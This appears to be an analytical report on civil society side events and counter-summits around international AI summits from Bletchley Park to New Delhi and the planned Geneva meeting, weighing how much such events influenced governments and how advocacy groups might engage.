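When organisers claim that an event influenced the government, they may mean that ministers or officials heard what people said, that a government text reflects it, or that the government made a different decision because of it. The third kind of influence matters most to the people affected and is the hardest to prove.

There is good evidence that people in government had the chance to hear the discussions at the Fringe. Regulators sat on its panels, and Chloe Smith, an MP who had recently run the technology department during Donelan's maternity leave, spoke there on Thursday. Donelan's appearance is weaker evidence, because a minister can speak and leave without hearing anyone else. Members of the People's Panel had another chance to be heard in March 2024, when they gave a joint presentation, *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2024), with the technology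 department and the Alan Turing Institute.

Some participants also had informal access. Neff writes that Google DeepMind's head of policy and a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures invited AI policy leaders who had been at the summit or the Fringe to a dinner on Thursday evening. The AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* describes Amba Kak, the institute's director, as one of three civil society representatives "at the summit table". That probably refers to a smaller session, since the guest list for the whole summit had 46 entries for academia and civil society. Contacts like these can matter as much as a formal submission, but they favour people who already work in the field.

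The claim that a government text reflected the Fringe is more doubtful. In February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper. The AI Fringe's report found it "encouraging" that this response reflected some issues from the event, including bias, data protection and skills. But the white paper, published in March 2023, already included fairness among its principles, and the consultation had closed in June, four months before the Fringe. The response would very likely have covered these subjects anyway. More convincing evidence would be a proposal that first appeared at the Fringe and then turned up in the response, such as the flight recorder.

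No public evidence shows that the Fringe or the Panel changed a government decision. The Panel's recommendations could not have affected the Bletchley Declaration, because members presented them two days after governments published it on 1 November. The Fringe also came too late to prompt the government's promise that its new AI Safety Institute would examine social harms, which Sunak made on 26 October.

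Later decisions mostly went against the Fringe's civil society partners. They wanted the institute to look beyond frontier AI and study how people used models in places such as hospitals. Instead, the government dropped bias from the institute's remit in 2025. The partners also said a data protection bill then before Parliament was the only near-term way to address harms from AI, but Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election without passing it.

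To influence the summit directly, the Panel would have had to finish several weeks earlier, with a place on the programme to present its recommendations and a promise of a written reply from the government. Its organisers asked for public participation in all future AI safety summits. However, a government that agrees to reply to a panel may also want to choose its questions. The Panel's independence let its members discuss social media addiction, a topic that summit officials probably would not have suggested.

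The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* also found that, across the summits up to New Delhi, governments gradually gave civil society more chances to take part, but it still had little power over agendas and outcomes. Deccan Herald's 2026 article *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* nevertheless judged that Bletchley Park had come closest to winning concrete government commitments and bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics.

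The Fringe and the Panel both continued after the summit. The Fringe returned for half a day in June 2024, after the Seoul summit, and later held a discussion with techUK about the New Delhi summit. Early in 2024, one Panel member spoke at a school conference on AI in Truro, and others joined a workshop on educational technology, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel Bulletin* (2024). Public Voices in AI, a research project on public attitudes, later worked with the Panel. The members had asked for the Panel to continue as part of a national conversation, and to some extent it did, though mostly through the work of campaigners and researchers.

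## Side events and counter-summits since 2025

The AI Fringe was friendly towards the Bletchley Park summit but had no official status. Parallel events since 2025 have varied more in their relation to the official summits. India's government recognised some as part of its wider summit programme, while the organisers of a counter-summit in Paris openly opposed the official meeting. Other groups held events to discuss a subject the hosts had dropped, or to bring together researchers, many of whom would already be in the city.

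| Event | Relation to the official summit | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance, New Delhi, February 2026 | Recognised by the host | How groups outside government can help govern AI |
| Contre-sommet de l'IA, Paris, February 2025 | Opposed to it | AI's effects on teaching, journalism and creative work |
| AI Safety Connect, New Delhi, February 2026 | Covered what the official agenda had dropped | Severe risks from advanced AI |
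| Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, Paris 2025 and India 2026 | Led by researchers and practitioners | How people affected by AI can shape it |

### An official satellite event

On 17 February 2026, the second day of the New Delhi summit, more than 400 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met in central Delhi. A research centre at National Law University Delhi organised the meeting with the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and human rights groups. India had recognised the meeting as an official satellite event, according to the meeting's agenda, *Reinforcements & Learning* (Global Network Initiative, 2026).

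Recognition probably helped to attract officials. The agenda lists a senior official from India's foreign ministry and ambassadors from France, Denmark and the Netherlands. It also lists Thomas Schneider on the opening panel. He works for the Swiss office that is helping to prepare the next summit, in Geneva, so campaigners who wanted to influence that summit could meet him 16 months before it.

The programme covered both sides of the old argument about scope. One workshop was about frontier risks and the institutes that test for them. Its listed speakers included Nitarshan Rajkumar of Anthropic, Cyrus Hodes of AI Safety Connect and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which had signed the 2023 letter against the narrow agenda. Another workshop was about how to discuss existential risk, deepfakes and discrimination within one framework. Its speakers included the head of the Frontier Model Forum.

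Participants had limited time to discuss any of this. The eight workshops ran in two rounds of four, so nobody could attend more than two. The two-hour workshop on frontier risks had eight speakers and two chairs, which allowed an average of 12 minutes each if no time was set aside for the audience.

A month later, the organisers, the Global Network Initiative and its Indian partner, wrote that more people could take part in the summit, but that what academics and civil society groups discussed there had little bearing on what governments decided. This criticism is more credible because organisers usually have an interest in calling their own event a success. They added that India had granted civil society its place without negotiating the terms. India could therefore also withdraw that access, and it did so for many people two days after the convening.

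### The Paris counter-summit

The philosopher Éric Sadin, who writes about digital technology, and the journalist Éric Barbier, who leads on generative AI for the French journalists' union SNJ, organised the Contre-sommet de l'IA in February 2025. They held it at the Théâtre de la Concorde, about 400 metres from the Grand Palais, where the official summit had some 1,500 guests.

The counter-summit's organisers wanted to show what lay behind the summit's façade. *Un contre-sommet de l'I.A* (Nouvel Hay, 2025) announced about twenty speakers for the afternoon of 10 February, including teachers, journalists, translators, dubbing artists, actors and trade unionists. *Sommet IA : la culture au second plan* (Pillaudin, 2025) later reported about thirty speakers over two days.

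The speakers mostly described their own work. They warned that employers were forcing AI into the cultural industries to raise productivity, and that it could replace people in comics, animation, film and music. The actor Vincent Elbaz said scripts partly written by ChatGPT were circulating, and acknowledged that he had appeared in films that used AI for some scenes.

Testimony like this can't show how common such scripts are, but Elbaz's second remark helps explain why the organisers wanted a collective protest. Individual actors who turned down every film that used AI might soon have too little work, even if they were well known.

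The official programme also covered culture. France held a weekend of cultural events just before the summit, where the culture minister, Rachida Dati, promised a national consultation on a market for creative work that respects copyright. However, the ministry's first concrete announcement was a fund to monitor threats to heritage sites, which would not help translators whose publishers had switched to machine translation. Microsoft promised $750,000 over four years for the fund.

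The disagreement between the two meetings therefore went beyond which subjects deserved time. Dati wanted AI to serve creators and assumed that they would use it, while many speakers at the theatre objected to the way employers were introducing it. Opposing the summit let them say so without softening their criticism for a host, but it also meant that nobody at the Grand Palais had to answer them.

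### AI Safety Connect and the reversal since 2023

AI Safety Connect, an event for people concerned about frontier risk, was held outside the main summit in New Delhi, at the Imperial hotel on 18 and 19 February 2026. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI co-hosted it. About 250 policymakers, researchers and industry leaders attended, compared with about 150 representatives at the Bletchley Park summit, which governments had convened to discuss much the same risks.

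The discussions were more technical than most at the main venue. The research group SaferAI presented a method, intended for policymakers, of quantifying the cyber risks from AI misuse. Stuart Russell discussed how an AI system could use people's behaviour to infer what they want. Other participants debated whether the United States could seek China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to chips. An official session with both governments present might well have avoided that question.

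One workshop discussed "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that governments should ban outright. Some attendees thought it achieved little. Nearly everyone there already agreed, the proposed lines were minimal (AI must not cause deaths or produce child abuse images), and nobody explained how governments would enforce them. A red line matters only if governments or companies accept it when they would rather not, but the people most likely to object have no reason to come to side events.

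On 17 February, some safety advocates in New Delhi organised an informal meeting with their own money. About 80 people registered and 30 to 40 came. The organisers put others on a waiting list because the room was too small. At least one campaigner stood outside the summit to call for a pause in developing superintelligent AI.

In 2023, those outside the official summit were mainly unions and rights groups that wanted a wider agenda than frontier risk. By 2026 many safety advocates were outside too, and the unions and rights groups still had little influence at the summits. Alanoca and Okolo observe that side events have become more formal meeting places for both the AI ethics and AI safety communities as the official summits have narrowed their focus.

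Safety advocates had lost their place at the centre of the summits, but government institutes were still testing models for severe risks, and Yoshua Bengio still presented the international safety report in New Delhi. Unions had no comparable network of institutes to study dismissals by algorithm, so exclusion from the summit was harder for them to make up for elsewhere.

People focused on frontier risk and people focused on present harms used to compete for time at the summits. That rivalry may have become less important now that neither topic gets much of the official agenda, because both groups share an interest in changing how hosts choose it. Some of them were on the same panel at the New Delhi convening.

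### A research symposium beside the summits

The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS) depends less on the official agenda than the other events do. It covers participatory AI, in which people affected by a system help design, test or oversee it. In an audit of a benefits system, for example, claimants might help decide which errors auditors look for. They may know that the system mishandles irregular wages, which an engineer might not think to check.

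An international group of partners held the first PAIRS symposium alongside the Paris summit in 2025 and the second in India a year later. In Deccan Herald, Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected by Data, one of the hosts, described the participants as including campaigners who resist AI, academics who study whether participatory audits work, and a few people in industry who try to build public deliberation into AI development. Tennison also organised the People's Panel in 2023 through Connected by Data, so PAIRS continues some of that work in a more academic form.

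A research meeting can be useful even if ministers ignore it, since someone who learns a better auditing method in New Delhi can use it at home. The summit mainly provides a date, a city and interested attendees. PAIRS has also been more consistent than the summit series, whose theme has changed with each host. The third symposium will run alongside the Geneva summit, according to an event listing by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation.

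The symposium has no route into the official negotiations. Tennison, who helped to organise some of the side events in Britain and France, thinks they were where "the real discussions happened". The discussion may have been better there, but governments settled the declarations elsewhere.

### How open the New Delhi summit was

India's summit was free to enter and, unlike its predecessors, did not require an invitation on most days. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) provides the best evidence about who controlled the programme. It analysed the 793 public events on the agenda and found that government bodies helped to organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations about 35%. If those two sets of events did not overlap, other groups organised the remaining 200 or so.

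Gupta founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group that often criticises the government. Gupta published the analysis the day before the summit opened, so it covers the planned programme and not what people said. It counts organisers, so it misses, for example, a trade unionist speaking on a ministry's panel. It also gives a workshop for 40 people the same weight as a session with heads of government.

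Gupta observed that the most prestigious sessions on the programme included a "CEO Roundtable" and a "Leaders' Plenary" but nothing comparable for labour leaders or human rights defenders. Terms such as "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries, while "innovation" and "growth" were very common.

The main complaint about access was about Thursday 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke and the heads of the leading AI companies attended. The Global Network Initiative and its partner wrote that civil society "was not permitted to attend" that day. Tennison wrote that most attendees had no access to the programme, which left no time for dialogue or dissent.

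*India AI Impact Summit Day 4 to be invite-only* (Gaurav, 2026) reported that the organisers' notice limited entry to invitees and delegates with valid badges. The notice did not single out civil society. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, explained that about 20 heads of state were coming and that the organisers did not want security restrictions to inconvenience the public. The organisers closed the exhibition for the day and kept it open on Saturday instead.

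Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) reports that an estimated 50,000 people were trying to get into the main venue during the week. That is a good reason not to admit everyone, but it doesn't explain who was invited. Company heads also needed invitations, and they were on stage with Modi.

The organisers could also point to their preparations. Northeast Herald's *Big Tech, Bigger Diplomacy* reported Krishnan's account of months of consultation, with more than 600 responses from citizens and meetings involving over 500 organisations. Six hundred responses is very few for a country of more than 1.4 billion people. The number of organisations is more impressive, but it doesn't show how many were companies or whether any changed the agenda.

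Openness helped by bringing in young Indians who were using AI in businesses and social projects, few of whom would have been invited to Bletchley Park. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation told Devex about "amazing conversations" with them in the corridors.

It also caused problems that the organisers could have reduced. Police closed roads so that dignitaries could cross the city, and Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that speakers and delegates missed their own events as a result. Many delegates told Devex that some of the best conversations took place at private dinners in nearby hotels. When the public venue becomes too crowded for serious discussion, people with contacts and money can meet elsewhere. Gupta reported that hotel rooms cost up to $6,000 a night.

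The dates also kept some people away. The summit coincided with the Chinese Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, as the American scholar Alondra Nelson pointed out on a panel there. The organisers had put the panel in a distant room, in the last session of the last day.

### Whether to engage at all

A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether civil society groups should take part at all. A small group that spends $15,000 to send three people to a summit can't spend that money on a court case at home.

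The institute gave several reasons to work nationally instead. It thought campaigns against the AI industry worked best within countries, or even within a single town where a company wants to build a data centre. Summits produce voluntary promises, which can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. The institute also found the summits' organisation opaque and many of the official channels for participation superficial.

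Amnesty International's research in India supports the national route. Amnesty found that an automated system in the state of Telangana had excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. Unlike a declaration by 90 countries, an Indian court or the state government could restore that help. A summit host is also unlikely to spend much time on the failures of its own welfare systems.

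After the New Delhi summit, Amnesty International said the summits had proved "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at securing binding protection for rights. In *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026), it called for legal bans on technologies incompatible with human rights and for better ways for the public to take part. The record so far supports the criticism about binding protection, since no summit in the series has produced a binding rule, but this doesn't show that the summits are useless for other purposes.

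Groups that join the summits can sometimes make smaller gains. The companies' promise in New Delhi to improve testing in neglected languages followed years of work by researchers and advocates. In Paris, where public-interest AI was an official theme, governments and philanthropies announced €400 million over five years for a new foundation, Current AI. That is a substantial sum for charities and public researchers, but it amounts to €80 million a year, compared with more than $200 billion of total investment in AI in 2025, according to Tennison.

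National advocacy is also more effective in some countries than in others. A group in California can lobby the legislature that regulates several leading developers, but a group in Rwanda may win a good national law and still have little influence over a company in San Francisco. For the Rwandan group, a summit may be one of the few chances to question the company's staff or find foreign allies.

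People who oppose a summit from outside avoid adding to its credibility. A host can use a photograph of a rights campaigner on a panel as evidence of inclusion, even if it ignores everything the campaigner said. Protests and counter-summits don't give the host that photograph, and they can attract journalists who are already in the city. But a boycott has most effect when the host needs the missing group, and one charity's absence makes little difference to a summit with 600,000 recorded participants.

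The AI Now Institute combined these approaches. Although it had doubts about the official process, its co-director was on the agenda of the official satellite event. With two partner organisations, it also planned a series of conversations with critics such as Timnit Gebru, Naomi Klein and Meredith Whittaker to challenge the summit's ideas about openness, sovereignty and development. It reasoned that even an unsatisfactory theme can start a useful argument, as the British focus on existential risk had started one about present harms.

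This seems the most sensible approach for a group that can afford it. Groups with less money probably do better to put national work first and attend a summit only when they have a specific request and know who could grant it. Simply wanting to be "in the room" is a poor reason to travel, because the important sessions may be closed.

### What Geneva offers before June 2027

The Swiss government is holding preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", with consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. According to BAKOM, organisers can announce their own events on the summit's website. As in New Delhi, some of these events get official approval. This gives outside groups several months to raise a subject, whereas the People's Panel finished after the declaration it might have influenced.

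The Swiss government invited ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and peace, to host a workshop in Zurich on 1 April 2026 to launch an early consultation (ICT4Peace, 2026). Two Swiss ambassadors working on the summit helped run the workshop. The discussion involved 42 invited participants, and an online call produced 55 written submissions, of which 52 answered the questions in substance.

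ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises both and makes 15 recommendations. Contributors were tired of declarations without results and wanted practical products, such as audit templates and shared tests. They asked the government to explain how it would set the agenda and choose participants. Some proposed fast visas and financial help for people from poorer countries, citizens' assemblies, and sessions where people who disagree must reach a joint position.

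The authors warn that the consultation was not a representative survey. Invited participants included people from Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Swisscom and at least six from the university ETH Zurich, but nobody from a trade union. Many written submissions came from staff of technology companies and consultancies. This may partly explain why the recommendations include attracting investors and helping small firms adopt AI.

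The report drew five priorities from the responses: trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI education and adoption, human rights and humanitarian law, and access for smaller states. Severe frontier risk was not among them, and some participants wanted less "risk rhetoric". By September, however, Daniel Stauffacher, the foundation's founder, was writing about the extreme risks of AI in the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* page. A host that relied only on the April consultation would miss this change in the debate.

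A more international group of over 65 people from five regions attended an online workshop in May. BAKOM, which co-hosted it, said that the summit's format and scope were still open. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) records that human rights came up first in every region. Besides frontier risks, participants wanted the summit to address surveillance, the taking of data without consent and the energy used by data centres.

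Participants' most consistent request was for money. Many of the organisations that study AI's effects in poorer countries can't afford to travel to Geneva, and their staff may not get visas. Participants also asked for a formal role in setting the agenda and a public register of commitments, with a deadline and a named person or body responsible for each.

The number of preparatory events will be poor evidence of success, as the 793 events in New Delhi showed. Nor would a mention of trust in the final text prove much, because the Swiss government has already made trust part of the summit's theme. These results would be more convincing:

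| Request | Evidence that it made a difference |
|---|---|
| Help for participants from poorer countries | The hosts publish how many people they funded and how many could not get visas |
| A role in setting the agenda | The programme includes a subject that outside groups proposed, and the hosts explain in writing which proposals they rejected |
| Access to decision-makers | Civil society groups take part in the same sessions as national leaders and company heads |
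| Commitments that people can check | Each promise has a deadline and someone responsible for it |

It will be difficult to trace who influenced the Geneva summit's position on frontier risk. If its declaration includes a plan for testing advanced models, ICT4Peace, members of the Swiss parliament and the 22 leaders who called for oversight could all claim some credit, but recent cyber attacks might explain the change better than any of them. The influence of a more unusual request, such as the public register, would be easier to trace. The summit series has no permanent secretariat, so the country hosting the next summit after Geneva would have to decide whether to maintain the register.
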